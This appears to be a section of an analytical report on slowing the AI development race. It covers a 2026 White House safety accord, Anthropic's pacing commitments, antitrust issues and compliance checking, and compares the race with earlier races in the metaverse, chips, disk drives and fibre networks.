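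OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, which is part of what Hassabis's body would do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

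The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if the accord's audits led every developer to raise the safety share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Developers would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, with 75% of their compute on research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

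*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it improves its safeguards against misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic treats its own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

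Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each new generation of models hopelessly short. If an AI that nobody can stop is six generations away, the waits add up to 84 days. The proposed legal wait of two to three months per generation would add 12 to 18 months.

Even 84 days is an overestimate, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, going without it for 14 days loses them only two or three days of progress. Häggström argues that Anthropic should stop unconditionally, whatever its rivals do. In Gan's model, if one developer almost stops, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, a large reduction but far less than a common rule achieves.

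### Rivals outside the agreement

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. Amodei also rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

The size of the American lead limits how long an agreement among American companies could delay AI progress. Amodei says these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Americans could give up six to twelve months of progress before losing the lead, either by stopping for that long or by working at half speed for twice as long. Amodei hopes that slowing down will add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so an American agreement would at best reach the low end of that range.

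But followers might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders. In Gan's earlier model of a pause, a follower six months behind needed twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. American export controls on chips could hold Chinese developers back further. China and the United States have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is far less than an agreement on the speed of development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with rules inside the United States instead of waiting for an international agreement.

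Open-weight developers pose a similar problem. They trail the frontier by four to eight months, so a six-week halt would let them close a sixth to a third of the gap. Once they publish a model's parameters, no agreement can withdraw them. A halt in releases would slow these developers more than a halt in training alone, because they can't distil a model that hasn't been released.

Complete openness would slow the race in Gan's model. If every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added. Research would fall to 0.06% of compute, the same as under a common rule. But real open-weight developers publish late and keep some research private. Gan also leaves out the foreign rivals who would read the findings.

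### Checking that developers comply

A developer gains the most from a secret advance when everyone else is keeping to the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators inside developers, where they could reveal a developer's progress before it releases a model. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

The threat to resume racing works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's public report. An evaluator could inform rivals without revealing a developer's methods by reporting only whether the developer had stayed within an agreed limit. Checking compliance in another country would be harder, as Amodei acknowledges, because its government would have to let the evaluators in.

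### Competition law and the leaders' interests

A joint delay could break competition law even if its purpose were safety. On OpenRouter, a model loses most of its share to rivals' newer models. If no developer released anything for six weeks, existing models would keep many of the customers they would otherwise lose, and the developers would profit from an agreement to withhold better models from them. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

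American law leaves some room for agreements between companies. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Department of Justice judges qualifying joint ventures and work on standards by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks the law should distinguish safety standards and limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The companies would face less legal risk if Congress imposed a limit than if they agreed on one themselves.

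In Gan's model, having more competitors makes the race more dangerous, whereas competition policy usually favours having more of them. Two developers use 11% of their compute for research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four use 95% and face an 81% chance. Each developer has the same amount of compute in both cases, so the comparison doesn't describe breaking up an existing company.

Critics suspect that the leaders want rules to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic's revenue would continue while its competitors paused. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long said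 one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on how it affects followers. If every developer has to slow down by the same proportion, their order stays the same. A limit on capability stops only developers who have reached it, so followers can catch up, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium. Amodei's proposed law is mostly a limit on capability. Parekh reports that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that it would block models whose safety and security hadn't improved along with their capabilities. That would shorten Anthropic's lead over smaller developers, although the cost of evaluators and security could still discourage a newcomer from approaching the frontier.

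Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, so investors didn't seem to think the plan would cost the company much.

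## The metaverse and three earlier technology races

A technology race can slow down without agreement or regulation. Meta has lost about $100 billion since 2019 on the division that was building the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Meta began to pull back because few people wanted the products and AI looked like a better use of the money. Chips, disk drives and fibre-optic networks had far more customers, yet many companies that raced to build them dropped out or went bankrupt.

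### What Meta spent

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Its Reality Labs division makes virtual reality (VR) headsets, smart glasses and the software for both. Fortune (2022) reported in July that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, was confident the investment would eventually bring in hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions.

Zuckerberg also had a defensive reason to want Meta to own the next platform, because it could then set the rules itself. Most people use Facebook and Instagram on phones whose software Apple or Google controls. In its results for 2021, Meta (2022) warned that changes Apple had made to the iPhone would keep making it harder to target advertisements and measure their effect.

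The table shows Reality Labs' results next to the operating profit of Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps, which paid for the losses. The later figures come from Meta's published results for 2023, 2025 (Meta, 2026) and the first half of 2026. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* ("Meta's net profit for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion") (杨, 2026).

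| Year | Reality Labs revenue | Reality Labs operating loss | Apps' operating profit | Loss as a share of that profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $28.5 billion | 16% |
| 2020 | $1.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion | 17% |
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | $56.9 billion | 18% |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion | $42.7 billion | 32% |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion | $62.9 billion | 26% |
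| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion | $87.1 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion | $102.5 billion | 19% |
| January–September 2026 | $1.3 billion | $12.8 billion | $67.4 billion | 19% |

The losses add up to $101 billion. News reports usually give lower totals because they start counting in late 2020. Newsio's *Meta’s Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter* (2025) gives a total of more than $70 billion, and TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) gives nearly $88 billion by mid-2026.

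Reality Labs' yearly loss nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, while its revenue fell slightly. It spent $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in 2021 and $9.70 in 2025. Anthropic, which also lost money in 2025, spent about $2.20.

Headsets have no equivalent of the ECI, so it is hard to say whether each step cost more than the last. Spending per generation is a crude measure. Reality Labs' total costs were about $43 billion in the three years between the release of the Quest 2 in October 2020 and the Quest 3 in October 2023. In the following three years they were $61 billion, and the next major VR device still wasn't on sale. But a growing part of that money went into smart glasses, so the comparison doesn't prove that better headsets had become more expensive to develop.

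### Few rivals and fewer users

Two of the world's richest companies entered the metaverse market and then retreated. One was Microsoft, which agreed in January 2022 to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion and said the deal would provide building blocks for the metaverse. Microsoft closed its own virtual world, AltspaceVR, in March 2023 and stopped making its HoloLens 2 headset in 2024.

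Apple released the Vision Pro in February 2024. It had a much sharper display than Meta's Quest 3, but it cost $3,499, seven times as much. The research firm IDC estimated that Apple sold fewer than 500,000 that year. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple had paused work on a cheaper, lighter version and moved staff to smart glasses.

Apple's experience shows that a rich follower could match or beat Meta's hardware with its first product. Apple gained little, because there were so few customers to win. Meta's losses also kept rising after Microsoft withdrew, which suggests that rivalry wasn't the main reason for the spending.

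Meta had trouble attracting users even at low prices. Its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained in October 2022. Meta had first aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year. Most visitors didn't return after the first month. Meta had a very large audience to promote the product to, since its other apps had 3.59 billion monthly users in December 2021.

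### How the spending outlasted investors' doubts

Investors objected early to Meta's spending. One morning in October 2022, the company's shares fell more than 20% after it forecast expenses of $96 billion to $101 billion for the following year. A Deutsche Bank analyst quoted in Statista's *Meta Platforms* called the forecast "the wrong number at the wrong time for investors". Between late 2021 and early 2023, Meta lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to The Block's *Nearing $14 billion*.

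Advertising sales and technology shares generally also fell in 2022, so the metaverse wasn't the only cause. But Meta's shares did much worse than those of its peers. Meta (2026) reports that $100 invested in its shares at the end of 2020 was worth $123 a year later and $44 by the end of 2022. The same investment in a group of comparable companies was then worth $92.

Meta's other shareholders couldn't vote to stop the spending because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Based on the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up 13% of the shares but 61% of the votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

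In May 2026, a proposal to end this arrangement received 26.5% of the votes. According to corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, it would have received 85.2% without Zuckerberg's votes. The result shows how far he can go against the wishes of other shareholders, but it doesn't measure opposition to the metaverse, because the vote was about control of the company in general.

The fall in the share price helped push Meta to limit its spending. The company cut thousands of jobs, and its total costs in 2023 were $88 billion, less than 1% more than in 2022 and well below the forecast. But Zuckerberg protected the project that investors disliked most, and Reality Labs' loss grew by 18% that year.

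He could afford to do this because the apps were very profitable. Even in 2022, when Reality Labs' loss equaled almost a third of the apps' operating profit, Meta had $18.4 billion of free cash flow. The apps' profit then more than doubled in three years. By the end of 2025, the $100 investment was worth $243, although Reality Labs was losing more than ever. Investors worried less about the metaverse because it had become a smaller part of a much more profitable company.

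### How Meta wound it down

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning to cut the budget of its metaverse group by as much as 30%. The group is part of Reality Labs and includes Horizon Worlds and the Quest headsets. Meta's shares rose by more than 3% that day.

The next month, Meta laid off about 10% of Reality Labs' staff, as many as 1,000 people, according to TechCrunch's *Meta burned $19 billion on VR last year* (2026). Zuckerberg said in prepared remarks published by Meta (2026) that most of the division's investment would now go to glasses and other wearables, and that its losses would probably peak in 2026.

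Most of the savings from the large cut to the metaverse went back into Reality Labs, the division that had been building it. In the first nine months of 2026, the division's total costs were $14.1 billion, only 3% less than a year earlier.

Meta announced a bigger change in October. Zuckerberg told investors that the company would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in VR and would slow its VR investment to prioritize what he calls personal superintelligence, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Quest headset sales had fallen again, though growing sales of AI glasses partly offset the decline.

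Meta could slow down without much risk of being overtaken. According to Output Lag, Quest is still the most widely owned VR headset. Meta's next VR device, a pair of glasses connected by cable to a small computer, is due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference is in sales. Reality Labs' revenue since the start of 2019 totals $13.6 billion, less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Reality Labs would have needed almost ten times its 2025 sales to cover that year's costs, even if the additional products had cost nothing to make. Anthropic's annualized revenue did grow ninefold that year.

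AI developers also face stronger rivals than Meta does in VR. Most of Meta's customers keep the headset they have when a new one is delayed, but an AI developer that delays a model can lose customers within weeks. That makes continued spending easier to justify, but also makes it harder for any one company to slow down as Meta did.

The metaverse comparison fits Meta's own AI programme better than it fits Anthropic. The same founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company, and revenue from the same apps funds the work. His reasoning is also similar. In October 2025, he said that estimates of when superintelligence would arrive ranged from a few years to seven or more, and that it was right to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases (transcript on AlphaStreet). Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* calls Reality Labs a "scarring" misuse of capital and says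 it left investors doubting Meta's plans for AI.

Losses alone can't show that such a bet is a mistake. If Meta had a 10% chance of gaining $1 trillion from the metaverse, spending $100 billion would have broken even on average. If the money came ten years later and Meta wanted a return of 10% a year, it would have needed a 26% chance. The same calculation can justify almost any AI budget, because the possible gain is even larger and nobody knows the odds.

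However, Meta's AI spending already has some visible benefits. Morningstar, which is less pessimistic about AI than other investors, attributes most of a 10% rise in Meta's ad prices to better advertisements. In the third quarter of 2026, ad prices were up 14% on a year earlier. AI may not have caused all of that increase, but Reality Labs had no comparable effect on Meta's main business.

Meta's data centres would also be useful without superintelligence. Zuckerberg said in the same call that the company could use extra capacity for its existing business or, in the worst case, stop building for a while until it needed more. Headset research is much harder to repurpose. In early 2022, Meta said that Reality Labs didn't yet need much data-centre capacity, so most of its spending produced designs and expertise rather than computers.

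Founder control may protect Meta's AI programme less well than it protected the metaverse. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, is more than seven times Reality Labs' expected loss, and the company now needs to borrow. Its long-term debt rose from $9.9 billion at the end of 2022 to $58.7 billion at the end of 2025, and it raised another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg's power to outvote shareholders doesn't oblige anyone to buy Meta's bonds, and the same limit applies to Anthropic's founders.

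### Chip making, where the race continues

Leading-edge chip makers have faced rising costs for half a century. They compete to fit more transistors onto each chip, and for decades the number doubled about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Their data cover about 43 years, or about 21 doublings. If the increase was steady, each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before, so the cost ratio r was about 1.14 in researchers, and somewhat higher in money because researchers' pay also rose. This ratio can't be compared directly with the AI leaders' estimated ratio of 9, because doubling the number of transistors isn't the same as halving a language model's reducible loss. Growth over time is easier to compare. At 3.57-fold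 a year, the leaders' training budgets take only about two years and three months to grow 18-fold.

Factories have also become extremely expensive. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce awarded the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC up to $6.6 billion towards three factories in Arizona, which TSMC expected to cost more than $65 billion in total, or about $22 billion each.

Most chipmakers couldn't keep up. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, gave up developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries survived by making older kinds of chips, which plenty of customers still wanted. An AI developer that leaves the frontier could likewise sell cheaper models, but it would face far more competition, because far more companies can run an open-weight model than can build a chip factory.

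A follower did overtake the leader. Intel was ahead for decades, but its 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late, and TSMC passed Intel around the time GlobalFoundries dropped out. Customers paid well for TSMC's chips. In 2024, 69% of TSMC's silicon wafer revenue came from its 7-nanometre and newer processes, and its gross margin was 56%.

The chip race is the most encouraging precedent for the AI leaders, since it shows that a race can continue for decades with r above 1 if the market keeps growing. But the chip makers' leads lasted for years, not months, because a rival couldn't copy a factory by studying its products.

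### Disk drives, where followers innovated more

Disk-drive makers competed to store more data in the same area. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that between 1971 and 1988, the companies trailing the leader were the most likely to innovate.

That contradicts the patent-race models in which a follower gives up. The likely reason, as in AI, is that a company whose drives stored slightly less than the best could still sell them.

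Most disk-drive makers did not survive, even though they innovated. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen counts 17 of them in 1976. By 1995, all but IBM had failed or sold their drive businesses. Of the 129 other companies that entered the industry during those years, 109 failed. Customers benefited, as the price of storage fell by about 5% a quarter, or 19% a year.

Many successful newcomers made smaller drives that stored less. Existing customers didn't want these at first, but makers of desktop and portable computers did. The small drives later improved enough to take over much of the older market. A cheap open-weight model could threaten an AI leader in the same way, by serving customers who care more about price or privacy than about a small advantage in capability.

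Investors funded far more companies than the market could support. Sahlman and Stevenson (1985) report in *Capital Market Myopia* that venture capitalists put almost $400 million into 43 makers of one type of drive between 1977 and 1984. Each company's plan looked reasonable on its own, but the plans couldn't all succeed. The combined value of the industry's listed companies fell from more than $5 billion in mid-1983 to $1.4 billion at the end of 1984.

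The disk drive race continued after the crash. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) describes how about a dozen manufacturers had merged into three by 2016. This history suggests that a crash in AI investment could remove many developers without stopping progress at those that remained.

### Fibre networks, where demand came too late

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies built much more fibre-optic capacity than their customers needed. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that the US Department of Commerce repeated in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998). *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) found that traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and was by then roughly doubling every year.

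Traffic grows 8-fold in three years if it doubles every year, but almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. A company could therefore be right that demand was growing very fast and still build far too much.

Fibre capacity was also getting cheaper, whereas advancing AI at the leaders' pace is not. New equipment could send many colours of light through one fibre, each with its own signal, so existing cables could carry much more data. Followers could therefore afford to catch up. Several companies built similar networks along the same routes, and because one company's capacity was as good as another's, competition drove prices down sharply.

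The builders had borrowed heavily and couldn't repay their debts at those prices. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. WorldCom's huge accounting fraud contributed to its failure, along with excess capacity.

The cables remained useful after their owners failed. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing for only $250 million, and Level 3, another network company, took over the business in 2011. Internet traffic kept growing and eventually used much of the spare capacity. The original investors had been right about the technology but had paid too much for it too early.

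Something similar could happen to AI data centres if demand grows more slowly than developers expect. Their chips would probably lose value faster than fibre did, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The buildings and power connections should last longer than the chips.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the four cases with AI as of December 2026.

| Race | Did each step cost more? | Did followers catch up? | Did buyers pay for the lead? | Who funded it? | How did it end? |
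|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse | Unclear, though yearly costs rose until 2025 | Apple matched or beat Meta's hardware but sold few headsets | Hardly; revenue stayed near $2 billion a year | Meta's advertising profits | Meta moved money to glasses and AI |
| Leading-edge chips | Yes, by about 14% per doubling in research effort | TSMC overtook Intel, but most others dropped out | Yes | Chip sales, investors and governments | It continues among very few companies |
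| Disk drives | No clear measure | Often, and followers innovated more than leaders | Yes, but prices fell quickly | Sales, parent companies and venture capital | Most makers failed or merged, leaving three |
| Fibre networks | No, capacity became cheaper | Yes, with similar networks on the same routes | No, one network's capacity was as good as another's | Lenders and shareholders | Bankruptcies, then new owners used the cables |
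| AI | Yes, at the leaders' pace | Open-weight models within four to eight months; Anthropic and OpenAI are level | Yes, but a model's share of revenue soon falls | Sales, other businesses, investors, suppliers and lenders | It continues |
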